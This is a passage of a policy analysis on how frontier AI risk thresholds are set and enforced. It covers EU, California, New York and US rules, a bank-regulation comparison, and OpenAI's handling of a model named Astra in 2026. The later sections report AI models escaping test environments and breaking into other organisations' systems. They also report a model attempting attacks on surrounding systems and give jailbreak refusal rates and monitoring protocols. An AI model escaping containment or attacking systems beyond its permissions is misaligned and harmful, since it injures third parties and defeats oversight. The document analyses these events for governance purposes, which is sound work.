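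This is stricter than a marginal-risk clause, which compares a model with whatever competitors have released. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the signatory must know it in detail, so it will usually be one of the company's own. But a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without that assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code thus accepted most models of mid-2025 by default, regardless of the thresholds their developers had used. The exemption will matter less over time, because new frontier models will score higher than the exempted ones.

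The Code's section on model theft contains something like a marginal-risk clause. Signatories do not have to apply the Code's security measures to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This is partly sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But if one company publishes the weights of a very capable model, the duty to protect every weaker model ends immediately, even if nobody has judged the published one to be safe.

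### What California fixed and what it left to developers

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a large developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

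The legislature defined a catastrophe as an incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no minimum probability. Developers therefore decide how capable a model must be before they treat it as posing that risk.

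SB 53 is stricter than several frameworks about comparisons with competitors' models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't dismiss a danger because a competitor's chatbot would give the same answer. Anthropic used the same baseline in 2023 and later moved away from it. A developer can still put a marginal-risk clause in its framework, because the law does not prescribe specific safeguards.

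The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant framework or to follow it. Nothing in the law clearly allows an official to reject a threshold for being too loose. A prosecutor might argue that an absurd threshold does not identify dangerous capabilities at all, but the law deals much more with whether a developer publishes a threshold than with whether the threshold is good.

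Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. One included yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no such audits. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. These changes didn't alter the thresholds but made them cheaper or easier to ignore.

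One clause in SB 53 gives some support to Khlaaf and West's claim that military practice can weaken civilian rules. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract required a company to do something that its framework forbade, the contract would prevail. This narrow exception lifts the state's rule only to the extent of the conflict, so it would not change the company's obligations to its ordinary customers.

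### How New York replaced its own standard

New York came closer than California to setting a public limit. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Critical harm began at the death or serious injury of 100 people, according to the National Law Review. A court, rather than the company, would have made the final decision about which risks were unreasonable.

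Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to its broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it into line with California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the original article and no longer contains the prohibition. Under the amendments, a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

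Hochul had a point that "unreasonable risk" was not specific. The phrase includes no probability, and a developer could not have known in advance where a court would draw the line. The amended law is no more specific about how much risk is tolerable, but it removes that uncertainty by letting each developer decide.

This is the clearest case so far of a weaker approach spreading from one government to another. Both legislatures justified their laws partly by noting that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice". One state based its law on practices that companies had invented for themselves, and the second state gave up a stricter rule to match the first. There is no sign that the armed forces' standards played any part.

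New York is still stricter than California in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires them to describe their methods "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules and ask for more disclosure.

### Laws that follow a developer's text

A government can limit risk by setting a standard itself or by requiring developers to follow their own policies. In the second case, the legal requirement changes whenever a developer edits its policy. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind edited its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, removing the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate.

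Suppose that one of Google's models has doubled the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and that the law requires Google to follow its framework. Under the old text, the model would probably have crossed the threshold, and Google would have had to apply the safeguards or risk a penalty. Under the new text, Google could choose a more recent and faster baseline, find that progress had risen by much less, and lawfully do nothing. Google's legal duty would have changed without a vote by the legislature. If the legislature had written a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate into the statute, edits to Google's policy would not have affected that duty.

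Google DeepMind made the change before SB 53 took effect, so it did not alter any legal requirement. The same change today would alter what California requires of the company, as long as the threshold was part of its framework under SB 53.

American federal agencies avoid this problem when they make an outside technical standard binding. They have to name a particular edition, and a later edition binds nobody until the agency adopts it. California could likewise have held each developer to its existing framework until an official approved a new one. That would also have frozen mistakes, such as security promises that no company could yet keep. A compromise would be to let developers tighten their frameworks freely but require approval to loosen them. Somebody would have to judge the direction of every change, which is often difficult. More than one in six of the changed commitments that Zhu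 traced had become stricter in one respect and looser in another.

Fixed numbers have a different weakness, because their effect changes with the technology. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to between five and 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. The rules would then cover far more companies than the chairs had assumed, without any change to the text. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with much less computing power, the same threshold would become too loose.

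California requires a state agency to review its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year from 2027, to check that the law applies to the right companies. The agency doesn't have to review whether the thresholds those companies set for themselves are adequate.

There is some evidence that legal texts have already led companies to loosen their frameworks. Microsoft, for example, moved from six-monthly to yearly reviews, the minimum frequency under the Code. xAI is a less certain example. It replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with acceptance criteria that seem to borrow the Code's vocabulary. They include a "margin of security", and the Code asks for "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a "safety margin". But the Code also says that tiers must be measurable, which gives the AI Office a reason to ask xAI for numbers.

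### When legal force discourages loosening

Legal force can also discourage developers from breaking their commitments. Since the start of 2026, a developer that skips a test it promised to run could face a penalty of up to $1 million in California. A materially false statement about having run the test could also lead to a penalty, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Employees who assess catastrophic risks are often the only people who would know about a violation. The law protects them if they report one to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

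The ban on misleading statements might affect how companies describe their revisions. If a company narrowed a threshold today and announced, as Google DeepMind did, that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, it could be accused of misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. It could reply that it honestly thought the new wording was clearer, and the good-faith exception would probably protect it.

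But these penalties do more to discourage a company from breaking its promises than from rewriting them. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly sales has promised a safeguard costing $20 million. If it secretly skips the safeguard, it risks $1 million per violation in California and, if it has also breached the AI Act, up to $300 million in Europe. If it removes the promise, California only requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A large European fine could therefore make the developer more careful to keep its promises and more eager to drop the expensive ones. Rewriting carries some risk in Europe too, because the AI Office could find that the framework was no longer state of the art.

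A developer can also protect itself by making vague commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. A lawyer trying to reduce the company's liability would advise it to promise to "consider" pausing training when a model crosses a threshold, rather than promise to pause. The weaker promise is almost impossible to break, because the company can say that it considered pausing and decided to continue.

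Companies also have some choice over which document the law applies to. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, more ambitious document. If a court accepted that separation, Anthropic could break the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching SB 53's duty to follow its framework, although it still could not mislead people about its risks. One advantage for safety is that a company may be willing to aim higher in a document that cannot get it fined, but the best-known promises may then have gained no legal force.

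After SB 53 took effect, developers weakened a slightly smaller share of the commitments they changed than they had before, but there were so few revisions that the difference is almost no evidence of whether the law deterred weakening.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

California has been able to punish violations of its AI law since January 2026, but the public can learn little about how the law is working. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish its first yearly summary by January 2027, with the information anonymized and aggregated. New York's law is not yet in force.

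The EU's powers are stronger. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines. The first known use of these powers concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the summer, both companies disclosed that models had left their test environments during trials of cyber capabilities and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In October, the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai's report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

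The Commission may open formal investigations as early as December. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still examining the two companies' answers.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute among lawyers over whether the AI Act applies to such tests. Some argue that the Act's exemption for research covers them. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But signatories of the Code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and the Code requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days. If the exemption covers these tests, signatories have accepted duties in the Code that the Commission may be unable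 to enforce through the Act.

Whether the Act covers models before their release matters for thresholds as well as for test environments. A model may be most dangerous in that period, when it has few safeguards and its developer does not yet know what it can do. If the Act doesn't cover it then, the developer's own policy would be almost the only limit on it in Europe. California's law covers the internal use of models, but its penalties are much smaller than the Act's.

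An investigation of these incidents might not test whether either company's thresholds were too loose, because the Commission could find that a company had failed to contain its models without deciding how capable a model must be to require stronger containment. A case would be more informative if the developer had fully followed its framework and the Commission still found the risk unacceptable. That would show that the framework is only evidence of compliance and that the regulator can set a stricter limit.

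### A duty to list every change

California and the EU both require a developer to explain a revision to its framework, but neither requires it to identify each commitment it has changed. Zhu sees this as a gap in both laws. A company can justify changes to a whole group of commitments without mentioning that it has dropped a particular one. The Code also calls for a changelog on "how and why" the framework changed, but a general statement can satisfy that too.

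Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker, so that readers can check the list against the text. For Google DeepMind's threshold on AI research, the list would have had two entries, one for no longer covering models that could accelerate research but had not yet done so, and one for removing the doubling.

Listing every material change would not be a heavy burden. Anthropic's February 2026 revision contained 86 of them, so a full list with 30 words on each would have taken about 2,600 words. The company wrote 14,000 words about the revision.

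Zhu suggests that a redline would fulfil the duty automatically. That seems wrong, because a redline does not show which edits matter or whether they loosen or tighten the framework. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, it did not show this direction for two of the five material changes. A company could also hide an important deletion among hundreds of harmless corrections. A short list of the material changes with a redline attached would be better than either alone.

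Readers would also need access to the old versions. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so outsiders can read what Anthropic says it changed but can't check it. The AI Office could check, because signatories must send it every version of their frameworks without redactions. It could compile such a list for every signatory under the existing rules. New York's new office might be able to require one without a new law, through its power to add reporting requirements.

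Developers would still decide what counts as material, a word SB 53 uses without defining. They could also loosen a threshold, but the duty would let a regulator, a customer or a journalist notice within weeks, while the company could still reverse the change.

### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Bank regulation has a longer history of relying on companies' own assessments. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the first Basel accord, a 1988 international agreement, a bank needed capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Nearly all loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €1 million required €80,000 of capital, however likely the borrower was to default. Basel II (2004) let large banks estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models and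 enter the result in the regulators' formula.

A low estimate saves the bank money by reducing the capital it needs. For a standard loan to a large company, on which the bank expects to lose 45% if the borrower defaults, a 1% yearly chance of default gives a risk weight of about 92%. A €1 million loan then requires about €74,000 of capital. If the bank puts the same borrower's chance of default at 0.5%, the risk weight falls to about 70% and the capital to about €56,000, which is about a quarter less.

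Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig investigated whether banks took advantage of this. Their study, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, appeared as a European Central Bank working paper in 2016 and in the Journal of Finance in 2022. It used records of individual loans in Germany, where banks began to adopt the new system in 2007. Supervisors had to approve the models, so banks moved their loans over in stages and for some years had loans under both systems. A low estimate reduced the required capital only for loans under the new system. Both groups of loans went through the same recession, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rules from that of the financial crisis.

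Under the new system, the default rates that banks estimated were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under it defaulted more often and lost more money, yet had lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and reported a lower figure to the regulator. Banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

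In December 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors and central banks that writes the accords, agreed on a permanent floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure produced by the regulators' standard method. If that method gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The EU started with a floor of 50% in 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030, 26 years after Basel II.

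Bank regulators did tighten the rules, which is evidence against the idea that a loose standard becomes permanent once a government adopts it. But they took a very long time, and they acted after a financial crisis had made the harm from undercapitalised banks obvious. AI regulators would want to act before a comparable disaster.

In some ways, the banks had less freedom than AI developers do. Regulators wrote the formula and set it so that a bank's capital would have a 99.9% chance of covering its loan losses in a given year. The banks supplied only the estimates, and supervisors approved their models in advance. AI developers choose both the threshold and the tests, and nobody has to approve either. The German study supports the worry about editable frameworks only indirectly, because it shows companies underreporting risk under a fixed rule, not rewriting the rule.

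The evidence would also be much harder to collect for AI. Thousands of borrowers default every year, so researchers could compare the banks' predictions with actual defaults. If a developer calls the risk of a catastrophic attack "very low" and no attack follows, the estimate could still have been ten times too low. A floor like Basel's needs a standard method of measuring risk as its reference, and AI has none. A government could instead choose a set of test results that would require certain safeguards from any developer, regardless of the developer's own framework. In June 2026, the US government set its own threshold for cyber capabilities, but it classified the details.

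## June 2026: the US government sets a classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made a public agency responsible for deciding when a commercial AI model is dangerous enough to need special handling. Until then, developers had decided this under their own frameworks. The immediate worry was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order addresses the danger from commercial models but sets no reliability standard for AI that armed forces use.

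### How the order works

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The part on frontier models has four steps:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for the result.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War, consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
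3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Operators of power grids or hospitals, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had it.

The 30-day period ends when the partners receive the model, not when the public does, although the press often conflates the two. If the partners had the model for two weeks, the public launch would come about six weeks after the government first saw it.

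This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Under another clause, the order creates no new right that a company could enforce against the government in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore has no remedy under the order.

"You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, whom Breaking Defense quotes. He is right about the text, but in practice the NSA can't easily test an unreleased model without its developer's help. A company that declined would therefore probably get the label only after release, when early access no longer had a purpose.

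### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May, with the leaders of the main AI companies present. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. The draft then leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it. The draft gives the government access for "up to 90 days", so reports of a longer window are correct, though SiliconANGLE (2026) wrongly described it as at least 90 days. The rest of the section on frontier models hardly changed. The statement that no licensing is authorised was already in the draft, so it did not result from the last-minute objections.

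Those objections came from industry. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI, reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. Trump said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. After the signing, Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

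This is fairly direct evidence for Abiri's account of how the arms race weakens civilian safeguards, and the weakening did not require a military precedent. But the change shortened the review and did not change the threshold. Sacks also had a reasonable point, since a 90-day review takes up the whole gap between releases if a developer launches a new model every three months, and a voluntary scheme protects nobody if developers ignore it. However, the shorter review gives testers a third of the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the scheme, including a review too short to identify the risks, major developers declining to take part, and criteria that cover too few models.

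### What a secret threshold settles

Khlaaf and West's first claim was that developers decide how much risk is acceptable because no public body does. The order partly addresses this by having a government official with no models to sell set the threshold for cyber capabilities. The threshold covers deliberate attacks, which the nuclear safety goals left out.

However, the official does not decide how much harm is tolerable. The order calls for a capability threshold and sets no limit on how likely an attack may be or how much damage it may do. Crossing the threshold does not oblige the developer to do anything. The developer may offer access, but it still chooses its own safeguards and release date. An intelligence agency is also a poor substitute for the civilian bodies that Khlaaf and West wanted to set the tolerances.

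The order covers only cyber capabilities, one of the four dangers for which the EU's Code of Practice requires thresholds. American developers still set their own limits for the other three.

Nobody outside the process can tell whether the cyber threshold is tight or loose. Suppose the NSA's test has 100 break-in tasks and a model is covered if it completes at least 60. If the NSA later raises the pass mark to 80, or keeps it at 60 and makes the tasks harder, a model that once completed 70 may no longer be covered. Either change would loosen the threshold without altering the public text of the order.

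The threshold is likely to change. The order tells officials to "develop and maintain" the test, and the law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, presumes that this is meant to keep up with the changing frontier. There could also be good reasons to loosen the threshold, since a certain kind of model is less dangerous once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find. But Zhu could count how often developers weakened their commitments only because both the old and the new texts were available. The same count is impossible for the NSA's threshold because it is classified.

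When industry asked the NRC for a looser limit, both the request and the refusal were public. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the NSA's criteria will not go through the public notice and comment usual for federal standards. If developers asked the NSA for a looser threshold and got it, outsiders would probably never find out.

They can't even confirm that the threshold exists. In August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete, but the statement quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) doesn't mention the classified test. A columnist at Semafor suspected that the government had little to hide because nobody had yet worked out how to evaluate these models.

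The order also seems to have reduced what the public learns from civilian testers. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had completed more than 40 assessments of models under publicly announced agreements with developers. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, published a week after Trump signed the order, that officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on its assessments. The centre continued testing models.

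### What developers helped to write

Trump told officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. On 4 August the White House went over the finished version with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of this preview.

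There is no public record of which edits officials accepted. Developers influenced the terms of access, and some industry figures helped shorten the review, but there is no evidence that developers helped choose the cyber threshold. The order leaves that choice to officials, who may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but no company can demand to see one.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks, chiefly in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. They differ from the order in several ways:

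| Subject | Order, June 2026 | Framework, as reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks, neither of them clearly defined |
| Open models, whose weights anyone can download | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director designates covered models | Officials from several agencies review them |
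| What the developer hands over | A covered model, before its release to trusted partners | A version as close to launch as possible |

The exclusion of open models matters most. A model that can break into computers is at least as dangerous when anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. The order does not exempt such models, so the framework is looser than the order on this point, and the public learned of the exclusion only because somebody talked to reporters. The scope may already have changed again. On the day of the August meeting, officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

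The exclusion of open models has a practical explanation, since many of the best are Chinese and their developers are unlikely to volunteer them to an American intelligence agency. That is a reason not to rely on the scheme for Chinese models, but it doesn't justify excluding American open models.

One reported term, stricter than most existing rules, would keep the model in a high-security environment for the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees. Nolan takes this limit to cover the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use of a dangerous model before its release, which many earlier proposals for AI rules overlooked.

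### The reasons for secrecy and for a voluntary scheme

The order classifies the test but not the framework. It doesn't require officials to publish the framework, and they chose not to. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers. Officials appear not to have released it since.

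The government has explained the voluntary part more fully. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". It said the purpose was to share the most capable cyber models so that the government and operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences. On this account, the threshold identifies the models that defenders should see first, and was never supposed to limit risk as a nuclear safety goal does.

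The government has good reason to keep the test itself secret. Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, accepts that developers would game a benchmark almost immediately if they could read its prompts and scoring rules. Published attack methods would also help criminals. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who in June had called the order a step in the right direction, also accepts the case for secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. But he sees no justification for hiding definitions such as "covered model" and "state of the art".

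The NSA could publish its threshold and keep its tests secret, as an examination board can publish the syllabus and pass mark but not the questions. For example, it could state that a model is covered if it can break into a defended company network without human help in half of all attempts, without revealing the networks or the attacks. A developer might then train a model to score just below the threshold. The NSA could deter this by changing the tasks often. The same risk exists under the present rules, because developers that receive their assessments can learn roughly where the threshold is.

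Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West work, objects that the public can't judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who shaped the framework. Her objection is narrower than claim 1 and would apply even if the threshold were very strict.

### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the NSA helps to write the test and its director decides which models meet the threshold. A mistake would either delay a harmless model and waste the government's time, or let a dangerous model through without the early warning that the scheme is meant to provide. Liu also thinks that developers may stay away if they can't check that the NSA treats every company alike.

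Liu would give the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These already do classified work, and AI developers don't fund them. A centre would test a model against each standard and tell the government that the model exceeds it, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists memo puts the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It also recommends that the civilian standards agency, NIST, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage, and without published criteria the government could give that access to companies it already knows.

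The proposal would make errors in applying the threshold less likely, with modest drawbacks, but it would do little about the choice of threshold. The centres' reports would be classified. The centres are independent of the developers but not of the Department of War, which sponsors them and contains the NSA. Tillipman would go further by having the civilian centre publish a common method, letting accredited outsiders run the tests, and confining the NSA to a classified annex on threats. Outsiders could then at least see what the label meant. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman with a rival bill, also wants a civilian agency in charge.

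### Whether government contracts could make it compulsory

Tillipman mainly argues that the government can make a voluntary scheme compulsory by writing it into its contracts. She describes three ways to do this. Congress could require agencies to buy only from developers that take part, the White House could order the same through purchasing rules, or an individual agency could favour participants when it compares bids, without any new rule. If an agency scores bids out of 100 and gives five points for taking part, a developer that declines can still bid, but it has to score five points better on something else. If every serious bidder then joins, the agency loses little by requiring participation.

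She has good precedents. FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services, began as White House guidance, became practically necessary for selling them to the government, and is now written into law. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order. Main contractors also pass such requirements on to their suppliers, so the rules could reach a developer with no federal contract of its own. The big developers had also just seen the government blacklist Anthropic over a contract dispute.

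Other lawyers are more cautious, though they don't contradict her. Cooley emphasises that participation is not mandatory, while Ropes & Gray describes the prospect as "voluntary today, baseline tomorrow". This is still a forecast, as no tender or contract requiring participation seems to have become public. The precedents took years to become mandatory, and companies could read their requirements. An agency can't ask a supplier to meet a standard that neither has seen, so it would have to ask instead whether the supplier had been through the process.

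If the forecast comes true, it would be the closest example yet of Khlaaf and West's fifth claim, that military standards set precedents for civilian ones. A threshold set by an agency in the Department of War would influence which models civilian departments buy and, through those departments' suppliers, the wider market. But it would fit the claim fully only if the threshold were weak, and the public can't check that while the threshold is classified.

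The government has already shown that it can compel developers without contracts. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, each approved by officials. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports both cases and quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the result a "soft compliance system". She thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a national-security risk.

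The order's promise about licensing does not prevent these interventions. It applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The interventions also came before the deadline for the classified test. As the Cato Institute (2026) complained in July, no outsider knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

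## August to December 2026: what happened when models reached the thresholds

OpenAI's threshold for cyber capabilities is public, unlike the NSA's, which is classified, so outsiders could follow what the company did in August 2026, when one of its models seemed to have crossed the threshold. If developers loosen their rules once the rules start to cost them money, this was a likely time for OpenAI to do so.

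### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and no earlier model had reached it. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

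OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when a hardened browser opened an HTML file.

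OpenAI defined Critical in almost the same words in September 2026 as in April 2025, so it did not redefine the threshold to keep Astra below it. That is evidence against a worry Anthropic had raised in February, that companies are tempted to place a model just under a threshold when crossing it has burdensome consequences. But by 1 September the designation placed fairly little burden on OpenAI. The company had restarted its largest suspended training run four days earlier, and in the same post it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model that autumn as GPT-6 Astra.

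### What OpenAI had promised to do at Critical

The framework has a short instruction for a model that is Critical in cybersecurity. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for that level, it must "halt further development". The table compares this and the framework's other relevant provisions with what the company did:

| Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's conduct, August to December 2026 |
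|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified standards for the Critical level | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls, continued smaller-scale training, and restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development | Added isolated test environments, limits on internet access and monitoring of all Astra's work with tools |
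| Work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" | Said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model |
| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced an update on 18 August, after the warning about Astra, and does not appear to have published it |

Whether OpenAI kept the first promise depends on how one reads it. The halt lasts only until the company has "specified" a standard, and OpenAI listed stricter controls on the day it announced its suspicion. OpenAI could also argue that the rule never required a halt, because it applies to models that have reached Critical and Astra had not formally done so until September, when the new controls already existed.

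A stricter reader would expect all development of Astra to stop until OpenAI had set out a Critical standard detailed enough for someone to check. An appendix to the framework gives examples of safeguards and security controls, including the controls required at the High level. For Critical, OpenAI appears to have published only general descriptions in its posts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development "as required by" its framework, but the framework required a halt. OpenAI probably kept the literal terms of its promise, but the promise was weaker than the word "halt" suggests because the company could end the halt by writing its own standard.

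The most complete stop of the summer followed a real break-in by models below the Critical threshold, which was supposed to mark the most serious danger. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not placed any other model at Critical.

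Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the test conditions were more at fault than the threshold, because staff had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test. This supports Khlaaf's argument that harm depends on a model's surroundings, and is a reason not to rely on a framework that focuses on capabilities.

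The new precautions required substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. (This is about a sixth of the combined total, rather than the fifth Constantin gives, because 20 units of monitoring are added to 100 units of work.) If an automated monitor raises an alert that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

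OpenAI also had the easier option of invoking the marginal-risk clause it had added in April 2025. It does not seem to have done so, as none of its three posts on Astra mentions the clause.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. Anthropic had already held back the release of its Mythos-class models for that reason, but OpenAI also slowed training.

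### Whether Astra's safeguards were good enough

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and published some of the evidence. On a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model.

But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that detect misuse and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky. The calculation shows only that a refusal rate alone is not enough to judge whether the remaining risk is small.

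OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when given a very hard or impossible task. Astra never tried to, while Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of tests. This is encouraging, although Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

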